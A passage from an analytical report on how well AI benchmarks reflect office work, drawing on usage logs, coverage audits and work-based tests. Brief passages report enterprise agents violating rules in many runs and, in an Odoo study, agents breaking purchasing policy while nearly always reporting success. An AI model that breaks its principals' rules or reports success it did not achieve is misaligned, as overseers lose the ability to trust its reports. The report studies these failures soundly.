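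Epoch AI converts its index back into expected scores with an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, but it fits each curve to the scores of models already tested on that benchmark. An insurer would have to test several models on its own claims letters before it could draw such a curve. As for benefit transfer, the tables contain no information about the people who use the output, such as how long they spend checking it.

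### Invoices and company rules

The stronger model may not rank higher on a narrow office task. *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, an article by Teo published by the World Economic Forum in 2026, describes such a case. For a master's project at the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, Teo and a co-author worked with a company that handles over $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. They built a system of agents to resolve invoice errors and ran four configurations on the same 44 test invoices.

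The premium configuration, with the strongest reasoning model and a premium model for reading documents, resolved 91% of the 44 invoices without human help. A budget configuration resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved them all. Every failure was in spotting duplicates, where the system had to weigh five competing rules. Teo's explanation is that the premium model hedged on borderline matches that a simpler model just flagged.

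That is a difference of four invoices between the best and worst configurations. If the two were equally good, all four disagreements would still favour the same one an eighth of the time. The failures also come from one subtask, duplicate detection, so the result is closer to a single observation about that subtask than to 44 observations about invoices. Every configuration succeeds more than 90% of the time, which leaves little room for a more capable model to score higher. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026), a larger study of invoice reconciliation with 1,980 test instances, found that closed models had a slight edge in some configurations and that the best mid-sized open models matched them. It is safer to conclude that general ability stops helping much once cheaper models can do a routine task than that it makes results worse.

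Most capability benchmarks don't measure conduct, and an employer can't tell from a capability index how likely a model is to break rules. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) recorded violations in 918 of 2,304 runs by enterprise agents. Claude Sonnet 5 was in the worst group, below the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best group included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Nova Pro, though Nova Pro's runs cost only $22 in total. Claude Fable 5.1's runs cost $162, and it came in the second group.

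### Agreement with tests of office work

The most direct evidence for the transfer argument comes from comparing general scores with scores on tests that imitate paid work. Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks are tests of this kind, including GDPval, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations. Zhu left out each work test in turn and predicted a model's score on it from the model's average on the other 11 benchmarks. The average explained 77% of the variance in work-test scores, a correlation of about 0.88. Release timing and model scale alone explained 46%. Replacing the average with three separate factors raised the 77% only to 81%.

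This is strong agreement, though the 11 predictors always included the other three work tests. Zhu didn't hide all four at once, which would have been a harder test of whether academic benchmarks predict performance on office work.

The prediction typically missed by about 0.47 standard deviations, which lets a buyer estimate roughly how often it would pick the higher-scoring of two models. If the misses are independent and follow a bell curve, a model with a predicted lead of one standard deviation would score higher on the work test about 93% of the time. With a predicted lead of 0.2 standard deviations, which is more like the gap between close rivals, the figure falls to about 62%.

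Tests written for particular occupations don't clearly solve the problem. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) generated a benchmark for each occupation and compared the scores with GDPval results for the same occupation. The average rank correlation was 0.67. The occupation benchmarks matched or beat existing general benchmarks in most comparisons, but according to Zhu the study covered only ten models. With that sample size, if the measured correlation for one occupation is 0.67, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

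GDPval scores on Zhu's leaderboard are ratings from head-to-head comparisons of model outputs, so they don't measure how often a model succeeds. Even a benchmark that agreed with them perfectly would agree only on how models rank. GDPval scores are also still test scores, and Zhu leaves open whether any of the benchmarks predict how well models do on professional tasks in natural conditions, judged independently.

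## What employees ask language models to do

A buyer can't learn from test scores how much of the real work belongs to the task families tested, however closely scores on different tests agree. Measuring that requires a usage log, which records what people asked a deployed model to do. Another model has usually sorted the requests into categories. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all published large usage logs in 2026. Microsoft's covers office staff most directly, and it shows that most of what people type into a chat assistant is requests to edit text and look things up, while summarising, planning and coding are a small part.

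### Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, and it can draw on a company's files, emails and meeting transcripts. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 175,274 prompts that people typed into Copilot's chat window during one week in February 2026, with one prompt picked at random from each conversation. GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, categorised each prompt after reading it alongside three others from the same conversation. The sample excludes schools, universities and data that Microsoft keeps within the EU. Between 82% and 89% of the chat use was for work.

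Information inquiry (asking a question or looking something up) and content refinement (improving text the user already has) make up almost 60% of the prompts. Editing text alone accounts for nearly a quarter of all prompts. Writing new content, programming and analytical reasoning add about 20%. Summarising, ideation and planning, and meetings together make up about 7%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of prompts that involve the four benchmark tasks. Programming can't be much more than 8% of all prompts, because its 16% share among research and data staff is more than double the average. Adding the whole 7% for summarising, planning and meetings brings the total to about 15% at most. Explanation has no category of its own, but if every information inquiry counts as a request for an explanation, the total rises to roughly half.

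That count is generous, because many inquiries ask for a fact or a document, and about a third of the information seeking concerned the user's own company. The MT-Bench question about fiscal policy, by contrast, has the same good answers for everyone, and a model can give one without company files.

However, the log surely undercounts summarisation and coding. It covers only the chat window, so it misses commands inside programs, such as the one that summarises an email thread in Outlook. It may also miss a lot of coding. The share of programming prompts fell during the summer of 2025, and Counts and colleagues suggest that programmers may have been switching to specialised tools such as GitHub Copilot.

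The mix of tasks also varies by job. The table gives percentages of prompts for nine occupational groups. A language model assigned users to these groups based on their job titles. The last column covers everything except summarising and programming.

| Occupational group | Information inquiry | Content refinement | New content | Summarising | Programming | Neither of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
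| Software development and IT | 37 | 17 | 7 | 3 | 20 | 77 |
| Research and data analysis | 34 | 21 | 8 | 3 | 16 | 81 |
| Engineering and architecture | 39 | 19 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 87 |
| Human resources and administration | 28 | 31 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 91 |
| Creative arts and entertainment | 33 | 26 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 91 |
| Content creation and journalism | 34 | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 92 |
| Customer support and service | 29 | 32 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 94 |
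| Marketing and advertising | 26 | 35 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 94 |
| Real estate and property management | 30 | 38 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 98 |

### Scores when most of the work is untested

Curlew, the invented model from the sampling example, scored 90% on summarising and 55% on coding. Suppose a firm's software and IT staff use it in the proportions shown in the table, and that it does as well on their summaries and code as it did on the test. Those two kinds of request then contribute

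0.03 × 90 + 0.20 × 55 = 13.7

percentage points to its overall success rate. The other 77% of requests are of untested kinds, so, as with Heron, the range is wide: from 14% if they all fail to 91% if they all succeed. For marketing staff the sum is 0.04 × 90 + 0.02 × 55 = 4.7, so the overall rate lies anywhere from 5% to 99%.

The width of each range is the untested share, so better test scores don't narrow it. If a new version of Curlew scored 95% on coding instead of 55%, both ends of the range would rise by 8 points for the software staff and by less than 1 point for marketing.

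Curlew also scored 85% on explaining. Counting all information inquiry as explanation narrows the ranges to 45–85% for software staff and 27–95% for marketing. (The table has no column for planning, but it is a small category and would narrow them by only a few points more.)

The extremes are unlikely. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, so a model that summarises well probably won't fail at every edit. We could assume that Curlew's success rate on each untested kind of request lies between its scores on coding (55%) and summarising (90%). With only those two families tested, its overall rate would then be 56–83% for the software staff and 56–89% for marketing. These ranges are much more useful, but they depend mostly on the assumption, which we would be relying on for 94% of marketing's requests.

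An editing test would cut the untested share of the marketing prompts from 68% to 33%, because editing makes up 35% of them. Adding a test of writing new content as well would cut it to 18%. Another thousand coding items would not change the untested share, because coding is already tested.

### The long tail in ChatGPT Enterprise

OpenAI's log comes from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organisations buy and administer for their staff. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, used a classifier to assign 8,696,657 messages from 973 organisations to 60 task categories. They looked at each organisation six months after it adopted the product, to avoid mixing new and experienced customers.

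The first of two measures is reach, the share of active users who did a task at least once in the week. More than half did documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did what the classifier labelled technical digital work. Large shares also asked for topic overviews, business research, legal and regulatory help, data analysis, or help with finance and tax.

The second count, the share of messages, is more concentrated. Documentation, technical digital work and drafting messages make up much of the volume. Many people ask legal, tax and market-research questions, but they send relatively few messages about them. Industries also differ less in their share of messages than in reach. For example, far more people ask about finance and tax at finance and insurance firms than at other firms, but most messages at those firms are still about the same few kinds of writing and technical work.

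Even when use is counted by message, a substantial part falls outside the 12 largest categories. Microsoft's data also include many less common uses. Counts and colleagues also classified conversations by the work activities in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and what each involves. The 25 most common activities accounted for about two-thirds of what users were trying to do, and the rest was spread over more than a hundred others. Assessing regulations or policies accounted for 0.9%, responding to customers' problems for 0.7%, and preparing financial documents for 0.5%.

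This makes it hard to reach full coverage by adding task families. The first few additions help a lot, as the editing example shows, but after that each new family covers less than 1% of use. A random sample of real requests, like the one the insurer drew to compare Heron and Plover, includes the rare tasks in the right proportion without anyone having to identify them.

### Business software and delegated work

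Anthropic publishes data on the use of Claude in its Economic Index. According to the latest edition, dated June 26, 2026, Claude mainly produced documents and reports in 20% of work conversations, explanations in 9%, email drafts in 7%, and analyses and summaries in 6% (Anthropic, 2026). These figures cover Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, its agent for office tasks.

Explanations are the most common output across all conversations, including personal use and coursework, at 17%. This is nearly double their share of work conversations, so using the full log as evidence about workplaces would overstate how often employees ask for explanations.

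Personal and work planning differ in kind as well as amount. The personal plans that people ask Claude for are typically travel itineraries and workout schedules, while the work plans are mostly strategies for new ventures or for publishing content. *TravelPlanner* therefore tests the sort of planning that people do with a model in their own time.

Businesses also connect Claude to their own software through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. This traffic is concentrated in fewer tasks than chat is. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common O*NET tasks made up 33% of API traffic in February 2026, up from 28% the previous August. In the consumer chat product they made up 19%. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that computer and mathematical tasks made up 46% of API records, and office and administrative support made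 up 13%. Correcting errors in software alone accounted for one in ten records.

A coding benchmark therefore covers a much larger share of the API traffic than of the Copilot prompts. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the same API and splits each job into many small calls, which inflates the coding share. The classifier may also label these calls as different tasks, which probably makes the traffic look less concentrated than it is.

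The totals also pool thousands of customers, so the 33% does not indicate the coverage for any one firm. A firm that uses the API only to draft replies to billing complaints has one kind of target task, so its coverage is either complete or zero.

Anthropic also classifies conversations by how much of the work people hand over. It calls a conversation automated when the user gives Claude a task with little further input, and augmented when the user refines the result over several rounds, has Claude check something, or learns from it. In November 2025, 52% of chat conversations were augmented and 45% automated, though automation had been ahead three months earlier. The augmented share had risen slightly further by February 2026. Automation is much more common in API use, although its share fell sharply over the same months.

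The newest edition rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides for itself. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

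Most items in the four families consist of one request and one scored answer, which resembles the Claude Code session. The pass rate on first answers is a poor estimate of the success rate in a 13-round conversation, because the final text may be fine even if the first draft fails, or the user may spend so long on corrections that the final text wasn't worth the time.

### What people delegate to agents

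Chat logs also miss the use of agents, which is a growing part of overall use. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In the 28 days to June 11, 2026, only 17.3% of organisational users of ChatGPT or Codex used Codex, but it produced 63.3% of these users' output tokens across the two products.

Employees mainly delegate software work. Besides writing code, large shares of requests involve understanding existing code, checking changes, configuring applications and running engineering systems. *SWE-bench* covers only one part of this work.

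The jobs are also getting longer. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of Codex users with individual accounts who sent at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The sample was small and included only individual accounts that had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The percentages are therefore uncertain, but the twelvefold rise is stronger evidence that requests are getting longer.

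Organisations are also building their own working practices into the agent. About 30% of organisational Codex users invoked at least one "skill", a reusable set of instructions, in a week. Some skills contain a team's writing standards or the steps of a recurring report. A benchmark run without those instructions tests a different setup from the one staff use.

Among OpenAI's own employees, Codex accounted for 99.8% of output tokens, and they used it for recruiting, sales, planning and communication as well as software. Their mix of tasks is not representative, because they have unlimited use and know the models unusually well. But the difference between their use and that of ordinary firms suggests that the mix at those firms will change as staff get better access and more practice.

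### How much the counts can bear

All of these logs come from companies studying products they sell. Outsiders can't check the counts because the conversations are private. The two business-school academics on both OpenAI papers were paid contractors for the company. I expect this to affect the interpretation more than the numbers.

Counts and colleagues interpret the kinds of work that are rare in their log as room for Copilot to grow, but such work could also be rare because Copilot is bad at it. Their main finding is that people use an assistant connected to all their company's data largely to polish text and look things up. This finding is easier to believe because it isn't especially flattering.

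The classifiers may also mislabel prompts. Nobody at Microsoft could read the Copilot conversations, so the researchers refined their classifier on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that may differ considerably from office requests. Chatterji and colleagues mention an internal benchmark for their task classifier but give no accuracy figure. Errors matter most for small categories. If a classifier mislabelled one in twenty information inquiries as requests to summarise, it would add more than 1.5 percentage points to summarisation, which makes up only about 4% of most groups' prompts.

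The categories also differ between companies. Microsoft has a category for summarising, Anthropic combines summaries with analyses, and OpenAI's published list has neither. OpenAI might count a request to summarise a contract as legal advice or as documentation. When Counts and colleagues compared Copilot with ChatGPT, they had to match the two sets of categories by hand, and analysing an Excel sheet ended up under "technical help". The logs are good evidence for broad patterns on which they agree, such as the large share of writing, but not for differences of a few points between two companies' figures for the same task.

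Each task's share of use depends on what is counted. Early-career workers send eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm, and executives send fewer, so counting messages gives extra weight to what junior staff need. Counting tokens would give more weight to tasks with longer conversations. In Claude's work conversations, a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, and building an app uses more than three times as many.

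None of these units measures value. A single question about a contract clause can matter more to a firm than a hundred reworded emails. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around the model, which a count of messages would not show. A firm weighting test scores by its own log therefore has to decide whether its claim is about requests, hours or money. Marketing staff's rare coding requests get 2% of the weight by number, but could deserve much more if each one saved a week's wait for a programmer.

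### Use and need

A more serious objection is that usage reflects what models already do well, because people try a model on many tasks and keep the uses that work. A test suite weighted to match the usage log would therefore leave out the tasks on which models are weak, and its scores would be too high.

Suppose an insurer's staff need 100 letters and 100 account reconciliations a week. Their model succeeds at 90% of letters and 30% of reconciliations, so they ask it for all the letters but only 20 of the reconciliations. The success rate in the log is (90 + 6) ÷ 120 = 80%, but across everything the staff need, it would be (90 + 30) ÷ 200 = 60%.

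Weighting tasks by the log also understates the benefit of a better model. A rival that is equally good at letters but succeeds at 80% of reconciliations would score 88% on this weighting, a gain of 8 points that may not seem worth the cost of switching. Weighted by need, it would score 85%, compared with 60% for the current model.

Surveys suggest that how employees use language models differs from what they want from them. *Current and Future Use of Large Language Models for Knowledge Work* (Brachman, El-Ashry and colleagues, 2025), an IBM study, surveyed 216 knowledge workers and another 107 a year later. They already used models for tasks such as generating code and improving text, but wanted models integrated into their workflows and data. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed US workers and found that the occupations where people most wanted automation were underrepresented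 in the use of language models.

Scientists show a similar gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, somewhat more than its estimated 27.6% share of their time. Yet the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

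Counts and colleagues compared Copilot use with estimates of the work that each industry does. In banking, 140 of 238 work activities, including negotiating contracts, didn't appear in the Copilot data. These activities made up about 37% of the industry's estimated work. The corresponding share of work was 47% in consulting and 57% in manufacturing. Among the activities that did appear, an activity's share of users' goals had no correlation with its share of work in the US labour market (−0.01).

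Some of this mismatch comes from the O*NET database, which lists editing as an official activity for only a few jobs, although almost everybody in an office edits text. Some of the missing work is physical, particularly in manufacturing. The researchers also dropped any activity below 0.05% of the total, to avoid counting the classifier's mistakes, so the activities counted as missing include some that were very rare.

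It is also hard to show that people stopped asking because the model failed. The January edition of Anthropic's index found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, which would give people a reason to stop bringing it long tasks. The March edition found that the success rate of people who had signed up at least six months earlier was about 5 percentage points higher than that of newer users, and 3 or 4 points higher on comparable tasks. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better. But Anthropic points out that it can't observe the people who signed up and left. If those people got poor results, the remaining users would have a higher average success rate even if none of them had improved.

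Other explanations fit the surveys just as well. The people in the IBM study wanted models connected to their data, and employees will rarely ask a model to reconcile accounts it can't open, however capable it is. Company rules, habit and a better specialised tool would also reduce such requests. A firm could separate some of these causes by checking in its own log whether staff who got a bad answer to one kind of request made that kind of request again.

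The mix of requests can change within months. Between June and September 2025, information inquiry fell from 38% to 33% of Copilot prompts, while content refinement rose from under 22% to 28.5%. Task weights based on a June log would have been noticeably inaccurate by autumn.

The objection is much weaker when the claim is only about present use. If a firm wants to know how often a model will satisfy the requests its staff make now, a recent log of those requests is the best available list of target tasks. To learn what a model could do for the business, the firm needs a list of work that doesn't depend on what people have already tried, such as a week of task diaries from both staff who use the model and staff who don't.

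## Which kinds of work the tests leave out

Researchers look for what benchmarks leave out by matching test items to a list of the work people do and finding the kinds of work with few or no items. They agree that tests concentrate on software and information processing, and that few involve dealing with other people. Their estimates of the gap differ, mostly because they count it in different ways.

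### Matching test items to jobs

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, onto two lists from the O*NET database. One sorts 1,016 US occupations into 23 job families, such as legal work. The other has 41 work activities that recur across occupations, such as getting information or resolving conflicts. GPT-5 read each task's instructions alongside a list and picked every entry the task involved. For the larger benchmarks, the researchers sampled tasks until further ones added hardly any new entries, which left 10,288 tasks to map.

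The paper's main text reports a human check of 90 tasks by two annotators, with about 90% agreement with the model. An appendix describes the same check differently, with 20 tasks from each benchmark, three annotators, and agreement of 92% for job families and 93% for activities. The annotators disputed up to one mapping in ten, often because the task was vague. For example, a request to build a music recommendation system could count as media work or as programming.

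Computing and mathematics, here mainly programming, dominates the tests but accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. For a buyer of language models, that comparison overstates the mismatch, since much of the other 92.4% is physical work. A fairer comparison is with other jobs that people do largely on computers. Wang and colleagues had a model label each occupation's duties as digital or physical, and three job families stood out.

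| Job family | Share of the work that is digital | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

Mapping errors could change such small shares a lot, but even if the true legal share were ten times higher, it would be only 3%.

The tests also cover work activities unevenly. Test items concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when jobs are weighted by how important the activity is to them. Interacting with others is one of O*NET's four broad types of activity and matters in most jobs, but it is tested very little. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to convenience, which is also largely why the four standard task families became popular.

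### What a coverage figure counts

The same audit gives each benchmark a coverage figure:

coverage = categories that at least one task touches ÷ all categories in the list.

| Benchmark | Job families touched | Work activities touched |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 13.0% (3 of 23) | 17.1% (7 of 41) |
| TravelPlanner | 8.7% (2 of 23) | 44.4% |
| GDPval | 47.8% (11 of 23) | 58.5% (24 of 41) |
| All 43 together | 56.5% (13 of 23) | 85.4% (35 of 41) |

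The counts in brackets follow from the percentages. TravelPlanner's 44.4% doesn't match any whole number out of 41, but it matches 4 out of 9, and O*NET also sorts the activities into nine broader groups. The figure is probably the share of those groups that TravelPlanner covers, so it doesn't show that TravelPlanner involves more kinds of work than SWE-bench.

These figures give every category equal weight, however much work it contains, so they don't measure how much of a buyer's target tasks a test covers. A coding test that is limited to the computing family covers 4.3% of job families, but that family accounts for 7.6% of US employment and most of the work at a software firm.

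A single task is also enough for a whole category to count as covered. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports how many of each occupation's relevant activities its test items touch, and the number can be small. The score of 0.93 for survey researchers is based on 13 items that touch only one of 11 activities. The 145 items for regulatory affairs specialists touch 4 of 13.

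Wang and colleagues included only agent benchmarks. They acknowledge that simpler tests they left out, such as FACTS Grounding and MT-Bench, already cover small pieces of many neglected kinds of work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) covers a wider range of benchmarks. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, assigned 452 public benchmarks by hand to the same 41 activities. Processing information had 328 benchmarks, and making decisions and solving problems had 303. Performing administrative activities had four, and developing objectives and strategies had two. Seventeen activities had none, including negotiating, coaching, staffing and physical work.

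In Hudson's audit, 59% of the activities had some coverage, compared with 85% in the audit by Wang and colleagues. One reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues included Sotopia, a test of social intelligence, which also makes Hudson's zero for negotiating seem too low. Elsewhere Hudson is generous about what counts as coverage. For example, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, counts as evidence about "assisting and caring for others". I would trust the audits on which activities have little testing, but not on the exact percentages.

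### Reviewing work and structuring data

In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) grouped workplace tasks into six capabilities. The tasks came from an earlier study of more than 18,000 Danish workers, which had identified them as tasks on which ChatGPT could halve the working time. Miller and Tang then checked the groups against the 100 most common tasks in Anthropic's data on over four million Claude prompts. Technical assistance was relevant to 65.1% of this use, reviewing work to 58.9%, generating text or ideas to 25.5%, summarising and information retrieval to 16.6% each, and structuring data to 4.0%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several capabilities.

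About 20 benchmarks that leading AI companies reported for their models covered only technical assistance, information retrieval and summarising. In a wider search, Miller and Tang found two benchmarks for generation but no widely used ones for reviewing work or structuring data.

The 58.9% figure overstates the gap in tests of reviewing work. Correcting errors in existing software counts as both technical assistance and reviewing work, and SWE-bench tests a similar task. Other reviewing work, such as improving the tone of an email or finding mistakes in a report, had no test. Users ask for edits to existing text in nearly one in four Copilot prompts, and that share better indicates how much this gap matters in offices.

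Several benchmarks have since addressed the checking side:

- Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used language models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, each of which undermines a key claim. The 713 items test whether a model can find the error and say where it is.
- *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) does something similar for financial documents. Models missed errors most often in the middle of a document.
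- *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also measured how many planted errors AI reviewers caught. When it compared their comments with those of human reviewers, the two groups had flagged largely different paragraphs.
- *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) covers both gaps. Its eight tasks include checking manuscripts against a journal's rules, suggesting points for a review, and reformatting references. It also runs a short conventional program on the same items, which is a sensible comparison because some structuring work doesn't need a language model.

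Convenience has shaped these tests too, because a planted error gives the scorer a definite answer. A colleague who reviews a report must also decide which faults are worth raising and leave the good passages alone. The mismatch between human and AI reviewers suggests that a high score on planted errors may be a poor measure of that judgement.

### The right subject but the wrong requests

A benchmark can cover the right subject but leave out most of what people want from a model on that subject. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared about 6,000 climate questions people had asked chatbots with about 3,000 items from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. Another model labelled each question by topic, what the person wanted, and the form of answer they would expect.

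Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was 63 percentage points larger than its share of users' questions, while climate policy and the switch to clean energy hardly appeared in the benchmark. About 60% of the benchmark items were requests for a fact, compared with roughly 20% of users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or a piece of writing, and they expected paragraphs or lists rather than the single values or multiple-choice answers used in the benchmark.

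Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with atmospheric science questions alone to check whether the difference in topics had caused the others, and the differences in purpose and form remained. Adding policy questions in the old format would therefore have fixed only part of the problem. This is one benchmark in one field, and the users were mostly members of the public. But an insurer could make the same mistake by testing a model with multiple-choice questions about insurance when its staff mainly want it to write letters.

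### What workers want to hand over

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 tasks for 35 occupations, built around duties that workers would like to delegate. It draws on the survey behind *Future of Work with AI Agents*, in which more than 1,500 US workers rated the duties of their own occupations from 1 to 5.

JobBench's tasks differ from GDPval's even within the same occupation. Reporters most wanted help with checking facts against source material. In GDPval's reporting task, the model edits a story from a ready-made packet of sources. In JobBench's, it compares several years of water-quality data with official guidance and works out which communities are at high risk. For technical sales staff, the GDPval task is to produce a revised quotation, while the JobBench task is to prepare a complete bid using a site survey, internal prices and a competitor's quote. Li and colleagues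 picked these two occupations to make their case, so the benchmarks may differ less in other occupations.

The best of 36 configurations, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, scored 45.9% on the harder half of JobBench. The scoring is strict, since an answer earns credit for a group of related criteria only if it meets all of them.

### Six omitted kinds of work

A test suite limited to summarising, explaining, planning and coding appears to leave out six kinds of work, based on the audits and usage logs. The office examples in the table are invented.

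| Omitted work | Office example | Nearest tests | What they still leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising someone's draft | Shorten a colleague's proposal without changing what it promises | Rewriting tests, such as Open-Rewrite in Hudson's catalogue | The author's wishes and the firm's style |
| Finding company-specific facts | Find out what discount a customer got last year and who approved it | Atlassian's questions about its own acronyms | Every other company's records |
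| Checking others' work | Find the wrong exchange rate in an analyst's spreadsheet | Planted errors in papers and financial documents | Deciding which faults matter |
| Structuring records | Merge two customer lists without losing or inventing entries | Reformatting references | Large, messy records that other systems rely on |
| Negotiating and coordinating | Agree a later delivery date with a supplier, then rearrange two teams' work | τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers | Lasting relationships and people with competing interests |
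| Asking for missing information or declining to answer | Ask which budget a manager means, or say that the file doesn't contain the figure | Travel tests with unstated preferences or impossible requests | Knowing when a busy colleague would rather have a reasonable guess |

The tests leave out substantial parts of professional work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) sorted 12,464 O*NET task descriptions into 18 activities. Inspection and appraisal, which are close to checking others' work, made up 11% of the descriptions, record-keeping 7%, and coordinating or speaking for an organisation or client 10%. These percentages are shares of database entries and don't measure how many hours each activity takes.

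A test can also include the right kind of work without checking the part that matters. Hua and colleagues examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In one, the model writes a script that uploads a list of users to cloud storage. Six tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. The researchers wrote a script that scrambled every email address, and it passed all six. It failed only when they added a check that compared the uploaded rows with the original list. In 13 of the 25 tasks, a model's output could alter the source data and still pass, which would be a serious failure for anyone who keeps customer records.

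Ordinary test scores don't easily show whether a model will ask for missing information or decline when it can't answer. A typical test item has an answer and includes everything the model needs to find it, so asking a question gains nothing and declining loses a mark. Suppose 20 out of 100 office requests lack a necessary figure. A model that always guesses and a model that asks could have the same benchmark score, but staff using the one that guesses would have to catch as many as 20 wrong guesses. Even JobBench, which is a realistic benchmark, runs its agents with nobody to answer their questions.

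### Choosing a yardstick

The size of a gap in test coverage, and which gap is largest, depend on how one weights the work. The table shows a hypothetical firm that has four kinds of work and tests models only on programming. It weights the work by number of staff, total pay, requests in the usage log, and which kind of work staff would most like to hand over.

| Kind of work | Staff | Pay | Requests | Wishes |
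|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and editing | 40% | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Record-keeping | 25% | 17% | 15% | 60% |
| Negotiating with suppliers | 25% | 33% | 5% | 5% |
| Programming | 10% | 20% | 35% | 10% |

The programming test covers between 10% and 35% of the firm's work, depending on which column is used to measure it. The largest untested kind of work is writing letters when measured by staff numbers or requests, negotiating when measured by pay, and record-keeping when measured by wishes.

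Every measure has its own bias. Weighting by employment counts people whose work a language model can't do. Pay measures what the work costs the employer, not how much a model could help. Usage favours work that models already do well. People's wishes depend on what they find tedious and what they believe a model can do. JobBench combines wishes with other criteria. Li and colleagues ranked the occupations that passed their threshold by total wages, then dropped duties that they couldn't turn into digital tasks with a reliable score.

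The choice of measure should depend on the claim. Usage logs suit claims about the requests staff make now, while hours of computer work weighted by pay are better for claims about potential savings. Workers' wishes are most useful for deciding which tool to build first, since staff are more likely to use one that takes over a task they dislike. National figures are a poor substitute for any of these at a single firm. For example, the 7.6% employment share for computing is almost no guide to a bank's IT department.

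### Coding as a means to other work

Wang and colleagues themselves note that software can do many kinds of work besides programming, which is the best reply to complaints that benchmarks focus too much on coding. An agent that writes its own scripts can search a database, fill in a spreadsheet or operate an accounting system. OpenAI's staff already use its coding agent for recruiting and sales. If agents can do office work in general by writing code, a coding benchmark might cover far more than programming.

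Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, tested this directly by setting up a fictional company in Odoo, business software for managing sales, stock, purchasing and staff. The agent could act only by writing and running code. In one task, one customer needed 40 office chairs within seven days for at most $12,000, and another needed 30 within ten days for $9,000. The agent had to allocate stock and order manufacturing while keeping a profit margin of at least 25%. A program then compared the company's database with the correct result.

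On ten easy tasks, such as creating an order or choosing the cheapest supplier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% with little documentation and no special tools. But both Claude and GPT-5 did much worse as the number of constraints rose, often even though their code ran without errors. One agent, told to buy only from American suppliers, chose companies with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the database listed each supplier's country. Agents nearly always reported success. The software rejected badly formed commands but not commands that broke company policy.

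The study used 20 scenarios and models from 2025, so it is a poor guide to how often today's agents fail. Its more durable finding is that an agent can write code that runs but still breaks a business rule, and coding benchmarks mostly measure whether the code runs.

On JobBench, GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 specialised for coding, scored 26.0% in OpenAI's own harness, while the ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 34.3%. In a different harness the scores were 20.3% and 30.5%. These results suggest that specialising a model for coding doesn't reliably make it better at professional work. They don't show that training for code displaced office skills, because the coding version also scored lower on tasks from computing occupations, 24.1% against 31.6% in OpenAI's harness.

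A strong coding score is reasonable evidence that an agent can operate a company's software, but weak evidence that it will apply the company's rules. It is even weaker evidence that the agent can do tasks such as softening a colleague's email, where code is little help. Testing whether an agent applies the rules requires different test items. For the purchasing task, the scorer would have to look up the country of every supplier the agent ordered from.

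## Tests built from office and professional work

Since 2025, researchers and software companies have built tests from professional work. These tests add things that short benchmark items lack, such as a finished product, files to search, colleagues to question, a real company's records, or rules that apply all day. Models often score low on the more realistic tests, but low scores alone don't show that realism is the cause, because the tests also differ in their tasks, models and scoring, any of which can lower a score. The best evidence comes from a few studies that changed one feature of the work and kept the tasks the same.

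### Finished deliverables

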